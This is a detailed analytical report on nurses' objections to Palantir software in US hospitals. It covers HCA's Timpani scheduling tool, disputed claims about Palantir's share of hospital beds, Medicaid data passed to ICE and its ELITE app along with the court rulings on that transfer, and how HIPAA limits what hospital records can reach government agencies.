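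Nurses told Wired that some local managers could edit the schedules at first, but now have to flag a problem shift to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the nurse. A recent update to the app may reflect this change. Its listing says the update added "Centralized Scheduler permissions", but not what those allow. Managers may still be able to adjust a day's roster while Nashville controls the schedule for the weeks ahead, or the arrangement may vary by hospital.

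UE repeated the charge that the software takes staffing decisions away from local managers. If the nurses are right, that fairly describes HCA. But HCA made that choice, and it could return the authority to managers and still keep the software.

In 2023 Spears said the tool had cut the time spent on scheduling from between 10 and 20 hours a month to one, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Much of the time saved must have been clerical work that managers don't miss. Still, a manager who spends an hour on a month of shifts will accept most of the draft, so HCA's statement that people make the decisions can be true even when nearly all of the schedule comes from the tool's draft.

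### What nurses told Wired and AI Now

HCA began using Timpani at nine sites in 2023. When Wired published its investigation in early October 2026, the tool was in about 130 of the company's 190 locations. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, told the magazine that "no one is happy with Timpani", and five nurses at other locations had similar complaints. They described shifts with too few nurses or too few experienced ones, especially on Sundays, and hours lost to swaps and appeals. Two days after Bot Mutiny's summary, Twenter (2026) covered the complaints for the hospital trade press in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*.

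Retzloff said that she had asked for 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months, and that the software gave her different ones more than half the time, often on several days in a row. Full-time nurses on 12-hour shifts usually work three a week, or about 50 in four months, so she had probably specified almost her whole schedule. No hospital could grant that to everybody, but a success rate below half is still poor for a product that HCA promotes as good at accommodating preferences.

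HCA's figures look much better than Retzloff's because they measure requests for days off, while she counted the shifts she asked to work. In April 2025 the company said Timpani met 98 per cent of requests for days off, and by October 2026 it said nurses had to work on only 1 per cent of the days they had asked to have off. A schedule can grant every requested day off and still give a nurse a different three days of work from the ones she asked for.

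Lee Barker, an HCA nurse and union leader in Missouri, complained about days off, saying that work on red days was unheard of at the hospital before Timpani but that less than a year later essentially every nurse had been assigned one. HCA's average makes this less surprising than it sounds. If a nurse asks for 40 days off in a year and 1 per cent of such requests fail at random, they have about a one in three chance of losing at least one day. For essentially every nurse to lose one, the failure rate would have to be higher or nurses would have to make many more requests. Barker's hospital was probably doing worse than HCA's average.

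HCA's other figure is weaker. Michael Schlosser, the company's innovation executive, wrote in mid-2026 that over 98 per cent of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences", apparently in *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*. Retzloff, who has ten years of bedside experience, described recent shifts on which she was the only senior nurse among five. The most seriously ill patients had to wait, she said, while she helped the junior nurses with easier cases. Those shifts also had a mix of experience, so unless HCA sets a minimum for experience, its 98 per cent could include shifts like them.

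Six weeks later AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, published a longer study, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). It examines Timpani along with a patient-monitoring device and Epic's record-keeping tools. The study opens with "Susan", an invented nurse who cannot find anyone able to override the scheduling system. Her day combines the experiences of real nurses, so it illustrates the findings but is not an actual case.

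*研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, describes the study's design. The researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All participants belonged to NNU. Nurses reported that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. The study also found that hospitals often introduced AI tools without telling nurses what would change, and that nobody had made clear who was responsible when a tool went wrong.

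Wells and Park acknowledge that their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare one kind of hospital with another. The sample for Timpani may be even smaller, because the groups discussed several technologies and some of the nurses may not have used it. The study also adds little independent support to Wired's reporting, because both drew on members of the same union, in the same year, during its campaign against Palantir, and some nurses may have spoken to both.

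There is little evidence of staff opinion from outside the union. Anonymous employees of HCA Healthcare have left angry reviews of its staff app, *HCA Inspire*, in Apple's app store. One wrote that front-line staff, managers and directors all hate Timpani. Most of the reviews concern repeated logins and schedules that fail to load, and people who like an app seldom review it. Still, the reviews suggest that some of the irritation has nothing to do with union politics. HCA's magazine quotes a neonatal nurse who calls the app "super easy to use", but staff speaking in their employer's magazine are no more neutral than union leaders.

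### HCA's reply and the missing evidence

In the Asheville story that Cardinal & Pine carried, HCA said that nurses designed Timpani, that it does not decide schedules by itself and that it uses no patient data. HCA told Wired it was wrong to describe the tool as designed to cut staffing at patients' expense. Schlosser claimed that Timpani had reduced managers' hours and the use of costly contract nurses, and had kept more staff in their jobs. Responding to AI Now, HCA objected that no one could measure the software's results by the opinions of 16 union members, 格隆汇 reported.

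That last objection is fair, since NNU represents about a tenth of HCA's roughly 100,000 nurses. But HCA's unpublished figures don't settle the matter either, and only HCA has the records needed to settle it.

HCA's claim that nurses helped with the design is plausible. Spears says his team began by asking staff at a Florida hospital about their problems, and nurses there wanted a better mix of experience on each shift. This doesn't show whether those nurses had any say over staffing levels or the decision to send appeals to Nashville.

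Timpani's forecast depends on how many patients a unit expects, and that number must come from hospital records. The claim about patient data can still be true if Timpani receives only totals, such as 22 patients on Tuesday, and no names or diagnoses. In that case, Timpani poses little risk to patients' privacy, and only other Palantir applications could justify the nurses' fears about medical records.

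No count of nurses per patient before and after Timpani arrived is available, so nobody can tell whether the tool left fewer nurses on shifts or only made understaffed shifts harder to change. The AMA's article about HCA says of workforce shortages that "the answer is not simply adding staff". Wells and Park reject the idea that there is a shortage, because they think hospitals cut costs by hiring too few nurses and then call the result a shortage. If they are right, a scheduling tool may help managers run a hospital with fewer nurses than it needs, but managers decided how many to hire.

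There is less evidence that the software harmed patients than that it annoyed nurses. Retzloff gave the most specific account, which described delayed care but no injury. Barker said that workplace injuries rose during the tool's first 12 months at the psychiatric centre where Barker works and that several colleagues quit over it, but gave no numbers or comparison with similar hospitals. Because HCA introduced Timpani in waves, it could compare staffing, falls, infections and resignations over the same months between hospitals that already had the tool and those still waiting for it.

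The union says that HCA has refused its requests for information about the technology. In July 2026 Angelique Russell, a former HCA data science manager, sued the company, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She also alleged that HCA routinely deleted the data the tool used to build schedules, which she said made it impossible to audit how well the tool worked. Her allegations remain unproven, and HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired reported the case. The union at Barker's hospital, with about 500 nurses, has filed a grievance over ignored preferences. The grievance will probably go to arbitration and may produce some facts sooner than the lawsuit.

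Palantir declined to comment to Wired by name. It has previously said that customers are responsible for their own data, policies and decisions. This argument is mostly convincing for Timpani, since HCA writes the rules and hires the nurses, though Palantir also advertises the savings.

### Whether HCA Inspire is Timpani

Nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville use HCA Inspire. The union says it is Timpani under another name, while Mission Health says it is a separate application. A factsheet from the union's allies lists the two names together as if they were one tool.

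HCA's public descriptions mostly support Mission Health's account. According to HCA Healthcare's *Nurse Resource Center*, Inspire is open to all the company's US employees, including those who don't work on wards. It has a social feed, notifications and achievement badges. Nurses can also look up their shifts in it, but the shifts come from another system. HCA names two that connect to the app, Timpani and an alternative called Facility Scheduler. In 2024 the app served users of both. According to its listing that year, users needed a Facility Scheduler account to see a schedule, while HCA Healthcare's *HCA Inspire*, the notes for a 2024 update, mentioned improvements "for Timpani users".

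Rebecca Speas, the cardiac nurse, told the Citizen Times that nurses at Mission see the name Timpani when Inspire updates or shows an error. HCA distributes the same app to everybody, and the notes for a recent version list fixes to both Timpani and Facility Scheduler, so nurses would see the name even at a hospital that had never used Timpani. The error messages are harder to explain, but they could come from code that the two systems share.

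Inspire is therefore the app that nurses use to reach Timpani at hospitals that have it, not Timpani itself. Nurses at Mission probably see schedules from Facility Scheduler in Inspire. A Mission schedule generated by Timpani would disprove this, but nobody has produced one. Hannah Drummond, the union organiser in Asheville, told Wired that she and her colleagues would fight any attempt to bring Timpani in. They have some reason to worry, because the app on their phones already has the connection to Timpani built in, so HCA could switch the hospital over with little visible change.

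### MaineHealth, Cone Health and TeleTracking

National Nurses United wants MaineHealth to cancel its contract for the Palantir tool that helps staff contest insurers' refusals. Palantir presented the work in a September 2025 video titled "Defending Maine's Medical Safety Net". Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, which oppose the contract, describe the tool much as MaineHealth does, saying it automates communications with insurers. Nebraska Medicine also uses Palantir's software for refused claims.

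Privacy is a greater concern with this tool than with Timpani. To contest a refusal, staff normally have to show what was wrong with the patient and why the treatment was necessary, so the tool probably needs patient records. MaineHealth has not told the nurses how it protects those records.

Much less is known about Cone Health, the Kaiser affiliate that National Nurses United accuses in its petition of automating unsafe staffing. The allies' factsheet names four national and four regional hospital groups as customers, but not Cone Health. The union may know of a contract from its members. But to support the accusation, it needs to provide at least the name of the application and an account from someone who works with it. Until it does, the accusation should not count as evidence in the argument about staffing.

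Palantir's software can also reach a hospital through another supplier. TeleTracking sells software that tracks beds and patients, and in June 2025 the two companies agreed to connect Foundry and AIP to TeleTracking's Operations IQ platform. They promised demand forecasts, help managing staff and beds, and a nearly live view across a whole region. *From Data to Decisions* (Kersting, 2026) reports a joint appearance at which their executives argued that the next breakthrough in healthcare would be a smarter system, not a miracle drug. These are the sellers' own claims, and they include no results from a hospital.

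A hospital that buys from TeleTracking could end up with Palantir's software without signing a contract with Palantir, and its nurses might not find out. This complicates the nurses' demand that hospitals cut ties with the company. In May 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 80 per cent of American hospitals, announced its own partnership with Palantir to change how it gathers safety data. Hospitals would find it far harder to leave their accreditor than to cancel a scheduling tool.

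### The claim about a fifth of hospital beds

National Nurses United claimed that Palantir "manages" more than a fifth of American hospital beds, based on a figure of 21 per cent for August 2024 that it attributed to a Palantir executive. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee credit unnamed "company executives". Their footnote cites an April 2025 Forbes article about Palantir suing a start-up, but links instead to a Forbes column about transparency.

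The executive's 21 per cent most likely counts every bed in every hospital group that has bought something from Palantir, judging by other figures from the company, which measure the size of its customers. In June 2023 CNBC reported that Palantir's technology chief put its share at 13 per cent of beds. The Milken Institute's speaker biography *Jeremy David* credits David with hospital partnerships that make up more than 16 per cent of American healthcare "by admissions". ViVE's *Drew Goldstein*, a similar page for David's colleague, puts the figure at more than 17 per cent.

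That method would count all of HCA's beds, although most of its hospitals did not yet have Timpani in August 2024. It would also count all the beds at MaineHealth, where the software is used to deal with insurers. "Manages" would therefore mean very different things at different hospitals.

| Hospital group | What the software does | Does it manage beds? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa General | Recommends where patients should go, and in what order | Yes, with staff |
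| Cleveland Clinic | Shows and forecasts beds, patients and staffing | It informs the people who do |
| HCA | Drafts nurses' schedules | No, it schedules the nurses beside them |
| MaineHealth | Helps staff to contest insurers' refusals | No |
| Cone Health | Automates staffing, according to National Nurses United | Unknown |

It would be fairer to say that hospital groups with about a fifth of the country's beds were Palantir customers in 2024. That is still a large share for a line of business that began with four employees in 2021, and it supports the union's argument that the company has become important to American hospitals. It does not mean that Palantir's software assigns patients to a fifth of the country's beds or decides how many nurses look after them.

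## How Medicaid data reached immigration enforcement

The health data in the union's complaint about ICE came from the federal government, not from a hospital that uses Palantir. State officials collect it from Medicaid applicants and send it to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of the federal health department (HHS) that oversees the programme. In 2025 CMS began sharing it with ICE and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). This sharing could continue even if every hospital in the country cancelled its Palantir contract, because the states would still report their Medicaid patients to CMS.

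### What Medicaid holds on a person

CMS keeps the states' Medicaid records in a national database, T-MSIS. It covers more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, a history of the lawsuit over the transfer. The records include names, addresses, Medicaid numbers and immigration status. The states that sued feared that CMS had handed over health information as well.

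ICE mainly wanted current addresses. Medicaid records are a good source because patients who move without telling the state can miss a renewal notice and lose their coverage. They have less reason to update the address on an old visa application.

Medicaid records include some undocumented immigrants, although most cannot join the federal programme. Emergency Medicaid pays for life-saving treatment, as The Washington Times (2025) explains, and some states offer fuller coverage at their own expense. The Economic Policy Institute, in *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*, lists seven such states and the District of Columbia. Together they covered about 2.3 million people, 1.6 million of them in California. The total is equal to roughly 3 per cent of the people in T-MSIS, and most of the others are citizens or lawful immigrants.

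Officials cannot easily use Medicaid data to identify the people ICE is looking for. According to KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*, some people eligible only for emergency Medicaid are lawful immigrants, and the version of the data available to researchers does not distinguish them. A person's immigration status may also have changed since the state recorded it.

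### The transfers of 2025

From at least 2013 ICE had a policy of not using Medicaid data to enforce immigration law, and it publicised that policy to patients. CMS also promised on its website to use their information only to run its health programmes. Both agencies abandoned these assurances in the summer of 2025 without telling the states.

On 10 June HHS officials told CMS to send DHS the names, addresses and immigration status of people on Medicaid in California, Illinois, Washington State and the District of Columbia. CMS had apparently gathered the files for an audit, announced in late May, to check whether federal money was paying for people without legal status. The Economic Policy Institute says the files covered "millions of undocumented Medicaid recipients", but its own figures show only about 1.7 million such recipients in those four places. Either the files also included many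 people with legal status or "millions" is too high.

Career civil servants objected to the transfer, according to internal memos obtained by the Associated Press. Harrison cites the memos in the account of the Chicago protest but misdates the June transfer to July. The agencies formalized the arrangement in an agreement of 9 July, which gave ICE direct access to patient records from every state through T-MSIS and another CMS database. Fortune put the number of patients at nearly 80 million.

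Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the states' case, wrote that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to all information about all Medicaid patients, including citizens. ICE had about five weeks under the agreement before Chhabria intervened. Having access doesn't mean ICE copied the records, and how many it copied in that time matters a good deal for the union's claim about ELITE.

### What an ICE agent sees in ELITE

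In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* brought Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) to public attention, drawing on internal ICE material, procurement records and an ICE official's sworn testimony. Later that month, the outlet published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

The application shows agents a map of people ICE might deport. Agents can filter them by identity details, criminal record, location or operation, and can draw a shape on the map to select everyone inside it. Each person has a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth and Alien Number, which immigration authorities use to identify a non-citizen. These details come from Particle.news' *Guide and Deposition Link ICE Raids to ELITE Targeting App*, a summary of the 404 Media reporting.

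The dossier also gives an address, its source and a "confidence score" out of 100. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished part of the investigation, includes two sample scores from the guide, 98.95 and 77.25. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, so an address from a recent Medicaid renewal would probably score high. But a precise score can still be inaccurate, and ICE was also paying private investigators and bounty hunters to verify addresses. The score measures only confidence in where the person lives, not whether ICE may lawfully arrest them.

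Agents have used ELITE's map to choose areas as well as individuals. Testifying about a raid in Woodburn, Oregon, an officer from ICE's Fugitive Operations said agents had used the application to find "target-rich" areas and had favoured denser ones. When agents stop people in a neighbourhood, they can also detain people whom the software never listed.

The guide lists HHS as a source of addresses, along with the immigration benefits agency USCIS and CLEAR, probably the Thomson Reuters product. The digital-rights group EFF noted that HHS includes Medicaid, and Fortune reported that ELITE uses Medicaid data. They are probably right, since the July 2025 agreement was designed to give ICE this kind of information. But HHS also holds the addresses of people who aren't on Medicaid. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reported that in September 2026 a New York judge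 refused to block the department's plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies. The guide is therefore strong evidence that ELITE uses HHS data, but weaker evidence that the data comes from Medicaid.

Neither Palantir nor DHS answered Fortune's questions about how ICE uses the tool.

### What the court barred and what it allowed

Twenty states, led by California, sued HHS and DHS on 1 July 2025. Kentucky and Wisconsin joined later, bringing the total to 22. The states' strongest claim was under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give proper reasons when they change a policy.

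Chhabria first ruled on 12 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) stopped HHS from sharing the states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement and stopped DHS from using the data it already had. Chhabria faulted the agencies for reversing a long-standing promise without weighing the damage to Medicaid or considering whether ICE could manage with addresses alone. He did not find the sharing itself unlawful, and noted that several statutes seemed to permit or even require it.

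The agencies then wrote the explanations they had left out. In November they told the court they had finished, and the states asked for a new injunction. Chhabria ruled on 29 December in a second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This time the government won on the data it wanted most, the identity and location of non-citizens. Federal law provides that this information "shall be made available" to DHS on request, and Chhabria held that neither HIPAA nor the Privacy Act prevented it. He called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but found that they gave sufficient reasons.

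Chhabria found the new policies too vague to let them apply to anything beyond basic details. Government lawyers had told the court at a hearing that ICE could obtain data only on people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but they wrote in a later brief that the policy did not rule out obtaining data on citizens.

| Period | What CMS could share with ICE from the states that sued | What the court barred |
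|---|---|---|
| June to 12 August 2025 | In practice, everything | Nothing |
| 12 August 2025 to 5 January 2026 | Nothing for immigration enforcement | All sharing for that purpose, and use of data ICE already had |
| From 6 January 2026 | Citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people not lawfully in the country | Health records, data on citizens and lawful residents, and any file from which officials could not separate them |
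| From late May 2026 | Nothing for immigration enforcement, during a temporary pause | All sharing for that purpose |

A DHS official called the December ruling a "victory for the rule of law and American taxpayers". The California attorney general's office told Axios that it was disappointed about the addresses but "gratified" that the more sensitive data remained off limits (*Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules*, 2025).

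Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, allies of the nurses, misstated one part of this when they wrote in their June factsheet that Medicaid officials had said they would not share immigration statuses with immigration authorities. ICE had asked for immigration status, among other items, and Chhabria expressly allowed CMS to provide it.

The restrictions also cover only part of the country, because the states asked Chhabria to protect only their own data, although they could have asked him to suspend the whole policy. The case therefore gave no protection to patients in the other 28 states. Of the eight cities where nurses protested in August, Palo Alto, Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland are in states that sued. Austin, Asheville and New Orleans are not, and Washington's local government was not on Chhabria's list either. The federal government could have passed an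 Austin patient's address to ICE without breaching the order.

### The file of 7 January

CMS could resume sharing on 6 January 2026. The next day it sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. The states spent months trying to find out what had happened.

The states first asked the government to confirm that it would leave lawful residents alone, so that they could reassure their patients. On 6 February government lawyers replied that a green card did not completely settle whether its holder was in the country legally, since a holder who committed a crime could face deportation. Two weeks later the lawyers wrote that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the difficult cases. They added that ICE had not yet loaded the data into any system its officers used, and on 13 March they repeated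 that the data was still not in the enforcement databases. This correspondence is in the Attorney General of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), which the states filed on 26 March.

Just before the states filed, the government offered to delete everything CMS had sent since the December ruling. It also explained that CMS had sent data on people whom T-MSIS listed as non-citizens. Because that group includes green-card holders and refugees, ICE received the details of many lawful residents, which the order did not allow CMS to send.

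At a hearing on 30 April, Chhabria warned that if the government could not be "sufficiently careful", it could not use the information. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reported that the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until the judge clarified the order. In late May, after officials admitted that the January files were too broad, Chhabria also paused the data sharing.

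In July ICE received the same file again when CMS sent it by mistake while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. Alberto Briseno, a section chief in ICE's investigations branch, told the court that staff had deleted it and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later ICE searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. Briseno then conceded that ICE could not easily promise it had found every version.

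### What ICE sent to Palantir

The states revealed Palantir's involvement in a motion they filed on 16 July. They had found that ICE passed the improper January file to Palantir, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), a report by Jude Joffe-Block of NPR.

In March, the states had asked for evidence of how ICE's contractors used the data. When they asked what officials had done to ensure that Palantir and other contractors had purged it, the government answered that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it from the chat. The government also gave the states a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file.

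Removing a file from a chat does not delete copies that people have already downloaded, as ICE had just discovered with its own staff. Palantir went further in its answer to NPR, saying that the dataset "was purged pursuant to government instruction", though this rests on the company's word. DHS did not immediately respond to NPR's questions about the transfer.

Palantir also told NPR that its customers "control their own data", and that its employees see the data only to help integrate and analyse it. This is a good defence against the charge that Palantir broke the court's order, because Chhabria's restrictions applied to HHS, DHS and ICE. CMS chose the wrong records and ICE passed them on. But ICE would also need Palantir to integrate the data before agents could search the Medicaid addresses in ELITE. Palantir described that work accurately in its statement, but did not explain there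 why ICE had sent it this file.

The Teams chat also does not contradict what the government told the states in February and March. Government lawyers could truthfully say that the data had not entered an "enforcement database" even if Palantir already had a copy, because a file in a chat with a contractor is not in such a database. NPR's report does not date the chat, but if the chat took place before those assurances, the lawyers left out something the states would have wanted to know.

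### Whether ICE "improperly obtained" the data

In its release before the August protests, National Nurses United wrote that ELITE "identifies people for arrest using improperly obtained Medicaid data". This makes two claims, one about how ICE got the data and one about what ELITE does with it, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

"Improperly" is a fair word for the file of 7 January, since the government admitted that CMS had sent more than the court allowed. It is also defensible for the transfers of summer 2025, though Chhabria's objection then was to how the agencies had made the decision. It doesn't fit the rest, because CMS has been allowed since January 2026 to share the addresses of people who are in the country unlawfully, except during the later pause, and the injunction never covered the 28 states outside the case.

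The claim that ELITE used the improper data is harder to support. ICE said that, as of mid-March, it had kept the states' Medicaid data out of its enforcement databases. By then 404 Media had published a guide that named HHS as a source of addresses in ELITE. Both statements can be true if those addresses came from states outside the lawsuit, from another HHS programme, or from the data ICE received in 2025. The last possibility would help the union most. The states complained in March that the government's offer to delete data excluded anything ICE had obtained before 29 December.

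ICE's assurances also deserve some scepticism, because it had to correct its account of the January file within a day. But poor record-keeping is not evidence that agents used the file to arrest anyone. A careful version of the union's sentence would be that ELITE takes addresses from the health department, and that ICE gave Palantir Medicaid data it should never have had. Good evidence supports both claims, and together they are already a serious complaint against ICE.

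The union's insistence on the word "improperly" also makes its objection easier to answer. If CMS began sending only the records that Chhabria allows, the legal objection would mostly disappear, but ICE would still be using a health programme to find people, which most of the nurses who marched would presumably also oppose.

The dispute over which records ICE could have continued after the protests. The Justice Department had asked for data on all immigrants without some form of permanent status. On 3 September, a week after the nurses' rallies, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid, unexpired visas. The judge was also sceptical about including people under Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which shields some immigrants who came as children, and Temporary Protected Status, which covers people from countries in crisis. "They are here lawfully,"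 Chhabria said, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*, from Becker's. The judge did not decide whether ICE could have those two groups' data, but told the 22 states and the government to agree on the order's proper scope, Law360 reported in *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

### The 500 babies and 6,000 children

The union also linked Palantir to ICE's detention of children, a claim its members acted out with baby shoes. Its release presented the roughly 500 detained babies and more than 6,000 detained children as part of "the cost of Palantir's technologies". Harrison restated this as a claim that Palantir's technology had "enabled" the detentions. Elizabeth, the Chicago nurse whom Harrison quotes, went further and held Palantir responsible for thousands of children disappearing into detention centres.

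National Nurses United gives no source for either number. It also doesn't make clear whether the 500 babies are among the 6,000 children, which ages count as babies, or whether a few hours in custody count as detention. The figures could well be accurate, but as the union words them, they count children whom ICE and CBP detained over about 19 months, whatever led to the detention.

Some of those detentions probably had nothing to do with ELITE, which reporting describes as a tool for ICE. CBP officers don't need an address to detain a family that has just crossed the border or come to a port of entry. The union's figures combine the two agencies, so they don't show how many children ICE detained inside the country, where an application that finds addresses could matter.

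The dates don't match either, because the union counted from the start of Trump's second term on 20 January 2025, and HHS did not order the first known transfer of Medicaid data until 10 June. Almost a quarter of the period up to the protests had passed before those records could have helped ICE find anybody. ICE may have found the families of children it detained in those months through Palantir's other work or other data, but not through that transfer.

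Even when agents started from an ELITE lead, they were probably looking for a parent rather than a baby. They would have gone to an address to arrest the parent and then decided what to do with the child. The software could have contributed to the child's detention in such a case, but whether it made the difference would depend on whether ICE could have found the parent without it. ICE had other ways to find the parent, including its own files, commercial address data and the private investigators it was paying. Families who report to immigration offices for appointments have already told the government where they will be.

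Even so, ELITE probably leads to some arrests that would not otherwise happen, because it shows agents where many possible targets live and lets them select a whole neighbourhood. Some of the people arrested will have children with them. Working out how many children have been detained because of ELITE would mean going through family arrest records held by ICE, finding which arrests began with an ELITE lead, and estimating how many of those parents ICE would have found anyway. The union's release doesn't identify any child whose detention began with an ELITE lead, and one documented case would have been better evidence against Palantir than the total of 6,000.

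## Whether hospital records could reach the government

The Medicaid data that ICE obtained came from a federal agency, but many nurses fear a leak from the hospitals where they work. On the September march in San Francisco, Jennifer Lloyd and several other nurses told Gazetteer SF that Palantir might collect sensitive patient data, including citizenship status, and share it with immigration agencies. "It's breaking confidentiality laws," Lloyd said. The fear is that a hospital loads a patient's records into Palantir's software for an ordinary purpose such as billing, and ICE or another agency then uses them for its own purposes.

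Nobody has publicly documented a record passing from a US hospital's Palantir software to ICE. Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee come closest to claiming this, in a factsheet section headed "Healthcare data is being used for immigration enforcement". Their examples include the Medicaid transfers, the addresses that ELITE takes from HHS, and a clause in a New York hospital contract, but none shows a record taking that route. The lack of a documented case is some evidence that it hasn't happened, since journalists, lawyers and activists have all been looking, but it would be stronger evidence if hospitals let outsiders check.

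ICE could use a hospital record that didn't mention citizenship, because the record normally has a recent address and phone number and shows who paid. A bill to emergency Medicaid would be an unreliable hint about the patient's immigration status.

### What HIPAA requires of a contractor

HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, applies to hospitals and to contractors that handle patient records for them, called "business associates". The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, gives billing services as an example. Palantir is a business associate wherever it handles identifiable patient records for a hospital, as it probably does for MaineHealth's tool for contesting insurers' denials.

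The hospital must have a written contract with such a company, and HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists the required terms. The contractor may use or disclose records only as the contract permits or the law requires. It must report any other use to the hospital, hold its subcontractors to the same terms and, if feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends. Violations can bring civil and sometimes criminal penalties.

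Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a hospital's contract also cannot authorize a contractor to use data in ways that would be illegal for the hospital itself, with exceptions for the contractor's own administration and for combining data about health care operations. MaineHealth, for example, could not lawfully agree to let Palantir send patient charts to ICE whenever ICE asked.

These protections have gaps. An optional clause lets a contractor keep some records after the contract ends if it needs them for its administration or legal duties. HHS enforces the rules, and patients cannot sue under HIPAA themselves. They would therefore depend on the department that ordered the 2025 Medicaid transfers to punish a company for helping ICE. The most important gap is the phrase "as required by law", because it covers some government demands.

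### When an agency asks for records

HIPAA lets hospitals give records to law enforcement without the patient's consent in about a dozen situations. These four, from an HHS list, are the most relevant to ICE.

| What the agency brings | What the hospital may disclose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a warrant or subpoena from a judge or grand jury | The records it covers | A judge or grand jury stands behind it |
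| An administrative subpoena or similar demand, with no judge | Records relevant to a legitimate inquiry | The demand must be specific, and data without names must be inadequate for the purpose |
| A request for help in finding a suspect, fugitive, material witness or missing person | Name, address, date and place of birth, Social Security number and a few physical and treatment details | No DNA, dental records or tissue samples |
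| A request from national security officials | Records for intelligence and similar work | The officials must have authority under the National Security Act |

The law firm Nixon Peabody (2025) reminds health care providers that HIPAA permits these disclosures but does not require them. A court order can still require disclosure, and a hospital that ignores one risks being held in contempt.

The rules are less clear for administrative subpoenas, which ICE can issue itself without a judge's signature. Iliana Peters, who once helped to run the HIPAA programme at HHS, told a webinar that an administrative subpoena from ICE is not enough on its own, according to MyAttorneyUSA (2026). She said hospitals could insist on a judge's signature before even confirming that somebody was a patient. The HHS list is less strict and allows disclosure if the subpoena meets the conditions in the table. A cautious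 hospital can therefore refuse and leave ICE to go to court, while another hospital, on different legal advice, might hand over the record and stay within HIPAA.

The provision for finding suspects comes closest to what ICE wants, because it covers addresses. But the Network for Public Health Law's *Immigrants and Public Health* (2020) points out that remaining in the country after an unlawful entry is not an ongoing crime. A hospital would have good grounds to withhold the address of someone ICE wanted only to deport. The grounds are weaker for someone facing criminal charges, and perhaps for someone who has ignored a removal order, since ICE calls the unit that looks for such people Fugitive Operations.

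HIPAA also stops applying once a record reaches an organization that doesn't have to follow it, which the Bureau of Justice Assistance says includes most law enforcement agencies. Other laws, such as the Privacy Act, then govern what ICE does with the information, though that Act did not stop ICE from obtaining Medicaid addresses.

### Records without names

HIPAA's limits do not apply to records whose identifying details have been properly removed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the limits apply again if a hospital relinks the records to patients, and giving someone the code for doing so counts as disclosing the records.

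The New York clause concerns this kind of data. The Intercept (2026) obtained Palantir's contract with the city's public hospitals, which have since dropped the company. The contract allowed Palantir, with the hospitals' permission, to remove identifying details from patient records and use the resulting data "for purposes other than research". The Intercept noted that such provisions are common in contracts for health data, and HHS advises hospitals to specify in their contracts whether they allow this. The factsheet suggests that the clause is standard in Palantir's contracts, but it cites only this one.

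Activists in New York object that re-identifying people is often trivial. A date of treatment, an age and a postcode may be enough to identify a patient if someone can compare them with another list. The risk is real, but this would be a strange way for ICE to look for people, because it wants names and addresses. De-identification removes those details from hospital records, and CMS has already sent ICE both in bulk.

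The clause is more worrying commercially. Palantir spokesperson Drew Messing told The Intercept that the company handles hospital data only as its contract allows. But this clause lets Palantir do a lot with that data, and the patients never agreed to the contract.

### Separate installations and audit logs

Palantir also cites the design of its software as a safeguard. In a letter to EFF on 6 March, Palantir (2026) described each customer's installation as "legally, technically, and operationally distinct". Under this arrangement, MaineHealth and ICE would each have their own copy of the software, with separate data and user accounts. An ICE agent using ELITE would not be able to search MaineHealth's charts, just as using Excel does not let one company open another's spreadsheets.

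Within an installation, access controls restrict each user to the records their job requires. An audit log, which Palantir calls "indelible", records who opened which chart and when. If a billing clerk opened the chart of a patient whose bill was not in dispute, the hospital could find out afterwards from the log.

Customers' data stays separate only as long as the customers want it to. Palantir acknowledged in the letter that it helps government departments share data under formal agreements, and that ICE may receive limited information from parts of HHS. The software can evidently transfer data between organisations that have agreed to share it. A hospital's charts stay out of ELITE because the hospital has not made such an agreement, and because HIPAA would forbid a general one.

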